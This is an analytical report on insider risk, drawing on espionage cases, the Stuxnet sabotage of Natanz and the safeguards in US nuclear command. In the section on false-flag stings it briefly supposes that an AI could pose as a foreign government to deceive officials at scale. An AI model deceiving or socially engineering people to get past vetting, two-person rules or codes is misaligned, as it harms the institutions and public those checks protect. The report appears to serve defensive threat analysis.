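The 57 people recruited by foreign intelligence services are the most relevant cases for judging whether an outsider can win over an insider. Even if all of them had held clearances, the rate would be only 0.2 known successes per million clearance-years. This rate can't be compared directly with the 56 percent of San Diego hospital staff who clicked on a test email within eight months. Clicking a link takes a second and feels harmless, while a spy knowingly risks decades in prison. The hospital also emailed everyone, whereas foreign services have probably never approached most cleared people. The success rate per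 approach must therefore be higher than the rate per clearance-year, though nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say by how much.

### The rate per agency

The record looks much worse when counted by agency instead of by person. *Counterintelligence*, a chapter in a presidential commission's 2005 report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, concludes that foreign intelligence services penetrated every American national security agency during the Cold War, with the possible exception of the Coast Guard. In the twenty years before the report, they penetrated the CIA, the FBI, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the office that runs US spy satellites, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence official quoted in The Vindicator's *'Moles' work hard to steal secrets from the United States*, called it an "actuarial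 certainty" that foreign spies had got in again.

A tiny rate per person and a high rate per agency are compatible because an agency employs many people for many years. Suppose an agency has 20,000 cleared staff. (The number is invented.) Over 40 years they add up to 800,000 clearance-years. The formula for repeated phishing attempts works here too, with each clearance-year as one attempt:

P(at least one spy) = 1 − (1 − 0.0000005)^800,000 = 33 percent

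So a risk of one in two million per person per year becomes a one-in-three chance for the agency. That can't be the whole explanation, because most agencies of this size would then have escaped, and they didn't.

The average combines very different rates for different clearance levels. Of the 138 cleared spies, 95 had Top Secret clearances, but only about a third of all cleared people had them in 2019, according to ODNI. If the share was similar in earlier decades, people with Top Secret clearances spied at about four and a half times the rate of the others, or roughly once per million clearance-years. This difference makes sense because a foreign government has little use for someone who sees only routine documents. At an agency where everyone has a Top Secret clearance, the chance of at least one spy over 40 years rises to 55 percent. If foreign services concentrate on the agency, or if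 many spies go undetected, the rate could well be five per million, which would raise the chance to 98 percent.

Recent cases are in line with this. Between 2022 and 2025, three of the main US intelligence agencies each had an employee who leaked secrets or tried to give them away. In 2022 Jareh Dalke worked at the NSA for less than a month and then tried to give its secrets to Russia, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Former NSA employee from Colorado sentenced to 21+ years for attempted espionage*. In 2024 the CIA analyst Asif Rahman leaked Top Secret documents that ended up on social media, as the center reports in *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*. In 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch of the DIA after a sting, which is also how it caught Dalke.

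These odds are much less useful to an attacker who needs a particular system than to a foreign service that will accept any spy. Suppose that only ten people administer the system, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of turning in a given year. The chance that any of them turns that year is one in 100,000. A determined effort to recruit them would raise that chance, but even if it made each of them a thousand times more likely to turn, the chance would be about 1 percent a year.

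### Four long careers

Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer who worked on the Soviet Union, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985 and offered his help. He spied for almost nine years. He betrayed nearly all of the CIA's important Soviet sources, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten of them. Herbig lists him as one of only four Americans who made a million dollars from espionage. The CIA soon realised it was losing sources but took years to work out why, and Ames passed two polygraph tests in the meantime. Investigators eventually noticed that he paid large sums into his bank accounts shortly after meeting a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

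His arrest did not deter Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer. By Herbig's dates, Nicholson volunteered to the Russians that June and spied until November 1996. Over more than eleven years, the CIA went only about four months without a known spy for Moscow in its ranks. Recruits or volunteers may be rare, but a single one can give a foreign service access for years.

Robert Hanssen of the FBI also volunteered. He approached Soviet military intelligence in 1979 and spied, with long breaks, until his arrest in February 2001. According to the commission, the secrets he gave away cost billions of dollars and led to the deaths of numerous human sources. The FBI knew that there was a spy but spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. Hanssen had never told the Russians his name, and the FBI identified him only after it bought material, including a recording of his voice, from a former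 Russian intelligence officer.

Ana Montes is the only one of these Americans who was recruited. In 1984, while studying part-time at Johns Hopkins University, she became friends with Velazquez, who was already working for Cuba. Velazquez assessed and recruited her, and in March 1985 the two of them travelled to Cuba on false passports for training, which included practice polygraph tests. Montes then became the DIA's top official on Cuba. According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), the secrets she could see included the identities of covert American agents. She also helped shape what the US government believed about Cuba, which gave the Cubans a little influence as well as information.

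A colleague reported suspicions about Montes in 1996. A DIA security officer interviewed her but found nothing he could act on. Four years later, the officer heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, and remembered her. The FBI arrested her ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because it feared she would pass on American war plans. She had been spying for about sixteen years. The colleague's report eventually helped catch her, but the case is discouraging for anyone who relies on staff reporting to stop a spy quickly.

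The Soviet Union had the same problem. Dmitri Polyakov, an officer in Soviet military intelligence, offered to spy for the Americans while in New York in 1961. He rose to general and supplied secrets for about two decades, including the names of Soviet agents and weapons information. Hanssen betrayed him in 1979, and Ames did so again in 1985. The Soviets arrested Polyakov in 1986 and executed him in 1988. The Soviet Union was a police state that watched its officers closely and shot the spies it caught, but it still could not keep a spy out of its own intelligence service, and it found Polyakov with the help of its spies in American agencies.

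In these cases, no stranger talked a serving officer into betrayal. Ames, Hanssen and Polyakov approached the other side themselves, and a friend brought in Montes before she joined the DIA. Cuba seems to have preferred to recruit early. A Cuban intelligence official recruited Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, then told Kendall to look for a job with access to secrets. He found one at the State Department, and according to Herbig the couple spied for thirty years.

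Recruiting people before they have a clearance avoids most of the measures that protect existing staff, but the recruits still have to pass vetting. The CIA had flagged about 40 applicants as possible double agents, according to a recruiter quoted by The Vindicator. The method is also slow. Myers needed several years to get a job with access to secrets, so a plan that must succeed within months could hardly depend on this method.

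All four of these spies stole information and did enormous damage, but none is known to have given a foreign government control of an agency's systems.

### Recruitment online

Foreign intelligence services used to find candidates at conferences and embassy parties, but can now search for them on LinkedIn, where people list their careers and sometimes their clearances. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were posing as consultancies, headhunters and think tanks to recruit current and former government employees. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency described similar methods in a January 2026 warning to companies with classified contracts. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told Parliament in November 2025 that two supposed headhunters on LinkedIn were working for Chinese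 intelligence.

Such warnings show that approaches are common but don't show how often they work. The head of MI5 said in 2023 that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online, a figure that includes people who gave them nothing. In the United States, DCSA identifies thousands of credible reports of enemy activity a year, but Herbig found only 16 Americans recruited by foreign services among those who began spying between 1990 and 2015. The two numbers cover different people and years, and somebody who accepts an offer is unlikely to report it. Still, the gap is so large that the great majority of approaches must fail, or at least produce no secrets that anyone later traces.

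Some recruitment attempts succeed. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who was in debt, answered a LinkedIn message from a Chinese recruiter in February 2017. He sold classified documents to Chinese intelligence within months, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Older methods also still work. According to the Justice Department, former DIA case officer Ron Hansen admitted that Chinese intelligence agents targeted him in early 2014 and that he began meeting them regularly in China.

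Both men had left government service. Former officials are attractive recruits because they often need work and their old employer no longer sees them every day. They can sell what they remember or have kept, as Ronald Pelton did when he went to the Soviet embassy in 1980 after leaving the NSA. But they can't insert a drive into a classified computer or approve a transfer, so they are much less useful for gaining control than for theft.

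Online messages have made volunteering easier too. Laatsch was a 28-year-old computer specialist in the DIA's Insider Threat Division, which looks for employees who might betray the agency. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer classified information. He was angry at the Trump administration and hoped for citizenship there. According to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, he attached photographs of his government identity cards with his name and face blacked out, but the FBI identified him from the details he left visible. The Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* says the FBI's operation began with a tip.

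An FBI agent posing as the foreign government's representative then wrote to him. Laatsch copied secrets by hand at his desk, folded the notes into his socks and typed them up elsewhere. On 1 May he left a thumb drive with nine documents in a park in Arlington, where the FBI collected it. ClearanceJobs reports that he was confident nobody could easily open an investigation into him without his noticing, because his computer permissions would have to change. The DIA's cameras were filming him at the time. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, and a judge is due to sentence him in January 2027.

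Bill Evanina, then the US government's chief counterintelligence adviser, said in an interview in Claims Journal (2016) that anyone who decided to steal government data "will be successful at it". Laatsch's case partly supports this. Blocking USB ports would not have stopped him, because he copied secrets by hand, and he got them out of the building even while investigators were watching him. But he failed to find a safe buyer, which was harder than stealing the documents.

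### Posing as another country

Laatsch decided on his own to spy, but he was wrong about who was receiving the documents. Dalke made the same mistake. According to the Justice Department, he sent four files of Top Secret information to an FBI employee he thought was Russian. Herbig describes several earlier stings. Brian Orr, a former Air Force computer engineer, sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000 to an undercover agent who he believed represented China. The FBI caught the Myerses by sending them a man who pretended to be Cuban. Kendall Myers had spied carefully for three decades, but he told the man that it might be fun to start again.

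Foreign services use the same trick, which they call a false flag. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who worked for a Chinese handler, met the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen at a party in 2006. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and raised the prospect of a lucrative consulting job. He also told Bergersen that the information was for Taiwan, a friendly government, when it was going to Beijing. Kuo first asked for unclassified reports and only later for restricted and classified ones. The FBI secretly filmed Kuo putting a bundle of cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket.

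Bergersen said in the same recording that he would go to jail if anyone found out. Like the NSA employee who lent Snowden his certificate, he knew he was breaking the rules and was deceived only about what he was helping. This kind of deception may be easier than persuading a loyal official to betray the country to its main rival, because the attacker can choose whichever cause or customer the official finds least objectionable.

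An AI could pose as a foreign government at least as easily as an FBI agent can, and it could keep up many conversations at once. But the FBI has advantages in these stings that an AI would lack. It usually begins with someone who has already offered secrets or come under suspicion, and it isn't harmed if a target gets suspicious and reports the contact. Kuo, by contrast, risked being caught. The FBI found his name in an address book while secretly searching the home of another man who was spying for China, and that led it to Bergersen. It arrested them both in February 2008, less than a year after Bergersen began spying.

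## The sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz

Between about 2007 and 2010, outsiders used a malicious program called Stuxnet to take control of machines at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, and damage them. The machines were in a guarded underground building, and their control network had no internet connection. This is the strongest public case of physical damage inside an isolated facility, and people with access to the plant very probably helped the program get in. Most specialists believe that the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, but according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*, neither has ever acknowledged the attack.

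### The plant and its defences

Enriching uranium means raising its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same equipment can produce the modest share that most power stations need or the high share that bombs need. Natanz used thousands of centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotopes. The plant linked them in groups of 164, called cascades.

Iran's standard centrifuge was an old European design that the country never managed to run reliably, according to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), a technical study of the attack. Iran tolerated the failures because it could build centrifuges faster than they broke. A protection system shut off each failing centrifuge while the rest of the cascade kept running. The saboteurs were therefore attacking fragile machines whose operators were used to seeing a few fail.

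The control systems had no connection to the internet, so Stuxnet would have had to reach them on a removable drive, as Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) point out in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* Iran had good reason to isolate the systems, because foreign spies were also interfering with its equipment in other ways. Albright and colleagues cite a newspaper report that one intelligence service had sabotaged power units Iran bought in Turkey. Isolation also caused little inconvenience, since centrifuges can run without the internet. According to Lewis (2020), people thought isolation made the systems impenetrable to cyberattack.

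The plant was less well protected in other respects. In 2008 Iran published official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in which the control room screens are legible, and Langner remarks that no Western plant manager would have cleared them for release. Brandon Valeriano, reviewing research on the case for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, calls Natanz a hardened target but its security measures "rather cheap". Public sources contain little about how Iran vetted the plant's workers or whether it had anything like a two-person rule.

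### What Stuxnet did to the centrifuges

Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges in two ways. An early version was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). This version secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, which raised the gas pressure and put more stress on the centrifuges. The institute suggests that this could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. A later version, first released in 2009, changed the centrifuges' speed.

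Stuxnet also hid what it was doing by showing operators normal-looking sensor readings that it had recorded weeks earlier, according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), a thesis that draws on books by the journalists David Sanger and Kim Zetter. Managers blamed the damage on human error.

The program's makers controlled the machines as well as gaining entry. They had put all the instructions into the program in advance, so nobody outside was steering the machines.

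### The recruited engineer

For nine years after Stuxnet was discovered, the public had no detailed account of how it got into Natanz. In September 2019 Zetter and the Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk reported in Yahoo News that the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, had recruited an Iranian engineer to help. The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* says the story relied on four intelligence sources, and quotes one who called the engineer "the most important way" of getting the virus into the plant. He worked there as a mechanic for a front company, according to Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility*.

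SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet virus* adds that he first supplied data that helped the makers tailor the code to the plant. Later he either installed the code himself from a USB drive or infected the system of an unwitting plant engineer, though the sources evidently could not say which.

Modderkolk corrected part of this account in January 2024, after a two-year investigation for the newspaper de Volkskrant. The engineer was a Dutchman called Erik van Sabben, not an Iranian. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that the newspaper spoke to dozens of people involved, including 19 who worked for the AIVD or its military counterpart. Van Sabben was 36 and worked for a heavy transport company in Dubai, according to SecurityWeek's summary of the investigation. He had a technical background, did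 business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The AIVD reportedly recruited him in 2005, after the Americans and Israelis asked it for help.

Van Sabben may not have known what he was carrying. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) says that neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation. Iran Daily's *Americans played Dutch over Stuxnet* quotes a Dutch intelligence source who told de Volkskrant, "The Americans used us." If this is right, the Dutch service was deceived in much the same way as its agent, and van Sabben resembles Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst who knew he was breaking the rules but not which country he was helping.

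Official records neither confirm nor refute any of this. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, the Dutch interior minister said that secrecy laws prevented him from commenting on "alleged involvement". Parliament's intelligence committee, the CIVD, asked the government for a letter about the reports and held an extra meeting on it. Members then saw no reason to ask anything further, according to the CIVD's *Annual report 2024* (2025). They might have reacted that way to a false story, or to a true one that ministers had explained to their satisfaction. DutchNews.nl reports that the government of the day did not know about van Sabben's part, but Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* calls it implausible that the services acted independently.

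Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (September 2008) discussed a report in the newspaper De Telegraaf that the AIVD had been running an operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry. The service had recently called back one of its agents, reportedly because it expected an American attack. Stuxnet had not yet been discovered, so De Telegraaf's sources could not have been embellishing that story.

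A Dutch agent therefore probably took part in sabotage in Iran, but the details are much less certain. The 2019 and 2024 accounts are not independent because they share an author, and the first was wrong even about the engineer's nationality. The writer's sources may have been mistaken, or they may have been protecting van Sabben's identity. Reports of the later investigation also differ on when van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident. SecurityWeek says it was two weeks after the attack, while DutchNews.nl says it was two years after.

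### Whether he carried this code

One of de Volkskrant's sources said van Sabben installed a water pump with Stuxnet on it at Natanz. Langner told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". This is a strong objection to the pump but a weaker one to the rest of the story, because someone who installs a pump may have an excuse to bring in other equipment. Michael Hayden, who was head of the CIA at the time, said he couldn't confirm the method because it was still classified.

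The dates are a bigger problem for the popular version, in which one engineer, van Sabben, brought in the program that wrecked the centrifuges. If he delivered it in 2007, it cannot have been the version created in 2009. Costin Raiu, a former head of research at Kaspersky, suggests that van Sabben may have delivered the earlier, less damaging version, according to Hackread's *Dutch Intel Agent Deployed Stuxnet via Water Pump to Disable Iran's Nukes*.

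Researchers have better evidence about how the later version spread. Each copy of the worm kept a log of the computers it had passed through, so researchers could trace infections back to the first computer. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) traces the 2009 and 2010 versions to five Iranian companies. Most of them supplied industrial control systems, and one was probably Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges.

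At one company, the worm infected its first computer a few hours after its makers finished the file, if the date in the file is correct. Kaspersky argues that this almost rules out a hand-carried drive. At another company, the infection started on three computers on the same day, which makes an emailed attachment unlikely. The makers may have tricked somebody at these companies earlier, but the logs contain no evidence of it.

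Someone then had to bring the worm from a supplier into the plant. According to Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), Langner thinks the attackers relied on contractors who had legitimate access and didn't know they were carrying it. Albright and colleagues suggest something similar about the plant's own staff and their personal computers. Kaspersky's logs don't record the worm's whole route to Natanz, so this last step remains an inference, though a good one.

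The recruited engineer probably helped with an early version of Stuxnet, whose effect no outsider has been able to measure. The version that specialists link to a thousand broken centrifuges was more likely brought in by people who had been neither recruited nor persuaded, much as a thumb drive carried agent.btz onto a classified American network in 2008. The data the engineer is said to have supplied about the plant may have mattered more than anything he carried in.

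### What the operation took

The CIA and Israel's Mossad first asked the Dutch for help in 2004, according to OODA Loop's *Revealed*. Even if the early version reached the plant in 2007, getting it there took about three years, and the large losses of late 2009 came five years after the request. OODA Loop dates the engineer's recruitment to 2007 rather than 2005, but the total time is the same.

Aanonsen lists the NSA and Israel's Unit 8200, a military signals intelligence unit, among the participants, with the CIA in charge of operations. With Mossad and the AIVD, that makes at least five services from three countries. Aanonsen also lists US Cyber Command, but it only began work in May 2010, so it can't have helped plan the attack.

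These services spent years on planning and elaborate simulations. phreak-fm (2026) reports tests on real centrifuges at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex, but it is a blog and therefore weak evidence for such a claim. It also reports that Stuxnet exploited four previously unknown software flaws, each valuable on its own. The 2019 account also describes the front company.

Knowledge of the plant was probably the hardest thing to get. Albright and colleagues note that even international inspectors did not know exactly which control equipment Natanz used, so the malware's makers must have had better information. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Rebecca Slayton, a science and technology studies scholar at Cornell University, argues that this intelligence was the main expense. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running such a plant without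 writing it down, so hackers can't steal it from a computer, and spies on the ground have to gather it.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the total cost of the attack. Hayden reportedly told one of de Volkskrant's sources that Stuxnet cost between $1 billion and $2 billion to develop. This figure is second-hand, and Raiu and Mikko Hypponen of the security company WithSecure have expressed doubts about it. Slayton thinks the attack probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, but adds that both sides valued the outcome at much more than they spent.

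Langner disagrees that only a state could do this again. He argues that the methods are general and that later attackers can copy them, so the first attack of this kind was bound to be the most expensive. Copying would save a lot of engineering work, but he is mainly concerned with infrastructure such as power grids, and the methods used at Natanz would not reveal the layout of a different secret plant. AI may similarly make the programming much cheaper without revealing settings that exist only in an engineer's head.

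### Centrifuges lost and time gained

The usual estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright and two colleagues, who compared successive reports by international inspectors. In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed, its highest number up to then. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section, and the researchers inferred that about 1,000 centrifuges had broken and needed replacing.

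Iran's centrifuges normally broke at a rate of up to 10 percent a year. With 8,692 running, that would be at most about 220 in three months, so a loss of 1,000 was far above normal. But a batch of badly made centrifuges could have failed together. Langner cautions that nobody knows how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had an entirely different cause.

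Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts of the damage. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the country's atomic energy organisation, said that Iran's vigilance had stopped the virus from doing harm. Within a week President Ahmadinejad admitted that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". He had no obvious reason to invent a successful attack, so his admission is good evidence of some damage, though not of how much.

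The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* gives a higher figure of around 2,000 centrifuges. The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804, so the total could be close to 2,000 if nearly all of those had broken, but Iran may have disconnected many that still worked.

Estimates of the delay vary even more:

| Source | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|
| The Jerusalem Post | Up to a couple of years, according to analysts |
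| Slayton | Less than three months |
| Jon Lindsay | At best a temporary slowdown in enrichment |
| Ivanka Barzashka | Possibly a net benefit to Iran |

The Cato Institute points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms. Output rose even during the three months when the centrifuges were breaking. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and judges that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed.

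Stuxnet may have delayed enrichment even though the stockpile grew, because the stockpile might have grown faster without it. Albright and colleagues found that output stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to achieve, and that during 2010 Iran had to feed in more gas for the same amount of product. But the plant lost about an eighth of its centrifuges and was used to replacing them, so it would not have needed years to recover. A delay of some months fits the inspectors' figures best. The longer estimates seem to include other sabotage, and some people value the delay mainly for the time it gave diplomats before the 2015 nuclear deal.

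### Secrecy and discovery

Natanz is fair evidence for the view that every hardened target has a human way in. Iran knew that powerful states wanted to stop its programme, yet Stuxnet still reached the centrifuges, perhaps twice and by different routes. People carried the malware across the air gap, and the operators then trusted screens that showed them old data.

The case is much weaker evidence that a persuasive stranger could have done the same at short notice. About two years before the attack, the AIVD reportedly recruited a man who already had the trade, business contacts and family ties to travel to Iran without arousing suspicion. Few people would have fitted that description. The makers could wait for him because they did not need Natanz to fail on a particular day.

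The need for secrecy also limited how much damage the attackers could do. Destroying every centrifuge at once would have exposed the program immediately, but breaking a few at a time could continue for years. Albright and colleagues conclude that Stuxnet failed if its makers wanted to destroy the whole plant quickly, but may have succeeded for a while if they wanted a smaller setback that was hard to detect. An attacker who needed only one decisive strike would not face this trade-off, but would still have to prepare for years without being noticed.

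In March 2010 Stuxnet's makers infected Behpajooh, an Iranian automation company, and a month later the worm passed from there to what was probably the country's largest steelmaker. It then spread to hundreds of thousands of computers around the world, and researchers discovered it that June, according to PCWorld's *First Stuxnet victims were five Iranian industrial automation companies*. Kaspersky blames errors or design flaws for the spread, while Langner suspects that the makers no longer cared much about detection. Barzashka argues that Iran gained from the discovery because it exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises her evidence, which includes a rise in the number of Iran's centrifuges after the worm was discovered.

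## Nuclear command systems in the United States

Stuxnet worked because the machines at Natanz would run code from anyone who could load it. The designers of the American nuclear command system wanted the president to be able to launch its weapons quickly and nobody else to be able to launch them at all. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook. The two aims conflict because a check that stops an unauthorized launch can also delay an authorized one.

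An intruder could get into part of the US nuclear command system without getting near a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that it consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in aircraft and in space, including warning radars, communications satellites and flying command posts.

### From warning to launch

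Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress has to agree, and neither can overrule the order. The fullest public account of what happens next is by Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*. She interviewed Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, and Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner. Some details come from press reports, since the full procedures are secret. If the United States seemed to be under attack, the steps would be roughly these:

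1. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines almost immediately. Warning teams judge how likely it is that the attack is real, and ground radars can pick up long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch.
2. Officers hold an emergency conference, bringing in more senior people until the president joins.
3. The president chooses a prepared strike option from a briefcase that a military aide carries, asks for a new option, or waits.
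4. To order a strike, the president proves his identity to a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, with a code printed on a card.
5. The command centre turns the order into a short encrypted message containing the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and codes to unlock the weapons. It could send this within about a minute.
6. Launch crews open a locked safe and compare the message with sealed codes kept inside.
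7. If the codes match, the crews unlock the missiles and launch them at the set time.

Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, in separate launch centres. The two officers in a crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote, and two votes are enough to launch. On a submarine, four officers reportedly have to take part. Land-based missiles could launch within two minutes of the order and submarine missiles within about fifteen. Nobody can recall them after launch.

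The president's card does not unlock anything. Knight-Boyle repeats reports that Bill Clinton lost his card for months and that the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after he was shot in 1981. Someone who found the card, or who could imitate the president's voice, would still have to reach the command centre through the president's secure communications. Unless an attack appeared to be under way, the officers there would have time to ask why the caller wanted to use nuclear weapons. Kehler says they would ask, and would call in senior advisers.

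Missile crews have no such conversation. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground launch centre have almost no way of knowing why a president gave an order, so they can't judge whether it is lawful. They can check only that it is authentic. This makes them poor targets for a persuasive stranger, who could not supply the codes. If an attacker obtained valid codes, though, the crews would have little reason to doubt the order.

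### Codes, locks and second officers

The two-person rule applies whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and also in the launch centre. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), two certified officers must be on duty there, and both must authenticate an order before acting on it. One may sleep, except when the sealed codes are accessible, a code may have been compromised, or most kinds of visitor are in the room.

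As a further check, at least two launch centres must normally monitor each missile and be able to block its launch. If a single crew sends a launch command, a built-in delay gives other crews time to notice and stop it.

The two-person rule has an emergency exception, but even in an emergency, the U.S. Air Force forbids staff to use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. A caller who invented a crisis might therefore get an officer to bend some other rule, but the officer would know that no crisis justifies using a weapon without such an order.

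The codes are divided so that no individual or courier team may hold a combination that reveals everything needed to enable or launch a weapon, so recruiting one courier would not be enough. According to the Department of Defense, crews of land-based missiles, submarines and strategic bombers all need an unlocking code from outside, which arrives only after the president has authorised a strike.

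Some weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching them without the right code. Inside the warhead, safety switches respond only to particular signals. One signal is meant to show that a person intends to use the weapon, so engineers are not allowed to store it in the weapon. Another depends on the warhead's path, so a missile warhead should not arm unless it has followed a missile's flight path. Not every weapon has every feature, but a thief who stole a warhead would still have much more to do to make it explode.

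Staff who work with nuclear weapons must get a clearance and pass a reliability programme. According to the Department of Defense, the programme includes medical screening, a check of personnel files and professional qualifications, and an interview in which candidates can disclose anything that might disqualify them. Neither the clearance nor the programme measures how easily a person is deceived, so the codes have to guard against deception.

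Knight-Boyle concludes that a launch without the president's order is extremely unlikely. She criticises much else in the system, including the president's sole authority, so she has no obvious reason to overstate its safety. But she bases her judgement on the published design, not on tests of how well staff follow it.

### Four different kinds of interference

Reports of a "hacked" nuclear system could refer to any of four things:

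| Outcome | What an intruder would need | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a weapon | Valid codes, and crews who act on them | Authentication, coded locks, crews in several places |
| Blocking a launch | A way to stop the order on every route, or to disable the forces | Duplicate command posts and communications |
| Feeding false warning | Leaders who believe that an attack has begun | Independent sensors and people's judgement |
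| Stealing information | One insider or network that has it | Vetting, restricted access, monitoring |

Blocking a launch by persuading crews would be difficult, because a squadron needs only two of its five crews to launch its missiles. Six of the ten officers could refuse without preventing it. If the ground command centres stopped working, aircraft could take over. Attacking communications is a more plausible method, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Russia and China are developing ways to disrupt or destroy American satellites. Such attacks rely mostly on weapons and software rather than deception.

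A false warning is more worrying because the codes don't protect against it. If a president believes a false report of an attack and orders a strike, the order is genuine, and each later check correctly confirms that it came from the president. Stuxnet hid real damage behind normal readings, whereas an intruder in a warning system would be trying to show an attack that wasn't happening.

The main defence is to require two sources of warning that depend on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radars. This has worked against at least one accident. In November 1979, a training scenario got onto the live computers at the North American air defence command, which then showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ruled out an attack within minutes.

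The weakness of this defence is that it takes time. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and the Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Knight-Boyle warns that a president might order a launch before radar had confirmed the satellite warning. She also cites the false missile alert sent to phones in Hawaii in 2018, which officials took 38 minutes to correct by text message. The military knew that no missile was coming, but she asks whether people would have been so quick to assume a mistake during a crisis with a nuclear power.

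Some analysts think this danger is overstated. They argue that the president can always wait, since submarines would survive an attack on US territory, and that no president would treat an ambiguous signal as proof of an all-out attack. That seems right when tensions are low, but it is less reassuring during a war, when leaders already expect an attack and are most likely to believe an intruder.

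American policy is to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. General Anthony Cotton, a former head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions but keep to this policy. The policy should prevent software from ordering a strike by itself, but it doesn't ensure that the people in the loop have true information.

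### David Slater's messages

Theft requires far fewer people to fail, as the case of David Slater shows. Slater retired from the US Army as a lieutenant colonel in 2020 and became a civilian Air Force employee at Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska in August 2021. He had a Top Secret clearance and worked in a classified area.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Slater attended secret briefings on the war. According to the Justice Department, he then used a foreign dating site's messaging service to pass on what he learned to someone who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. She regularly asked him for secret information and called him her "secret informant love" and "secret agent". The Associated Press' *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025) quotes another message in which she hoped NATO was preparing a surprise for Vladimir Putin the next day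 and asked whether Slater would tell her.

This stopped around April 2022, when Slater also left the job. Public accounts don't explain whether the two were connected or how investigators found out. Authorities arrested him in March 2024. In July 2025 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose national defence information, and prosecutors dropped two other charges. On 8 October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $25,000 fine.

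Slater admitted passing on Secret-level information about military targets and Russian military capabilities. He also gave away American officials' travel plans, which could put those officials in danger, according to Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, an article from the Air Force investigators' press office. If the information about Russian forces reached Moscow, it might help Russia work out how the Americans had obtained it.

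It is not known whether the information reached Russia. The court papers do not name the contact or link her to any government, and prosecutors told the Associated Press that they could not provide that information. She may have been a Russian intelligence officer, a Ukrainian one, or someone else. Whoever she was, she used affection and flattery to get secrets from a vetted employee, which is social engineering. Slater knew the information was secret and that she wasn't allowed to have it, so at most he was deceived about who she was and what she felt for him. The same is largely true of Benjamin Bishop, the contractor at Pacific Command who gave secrets to a Chinese student.

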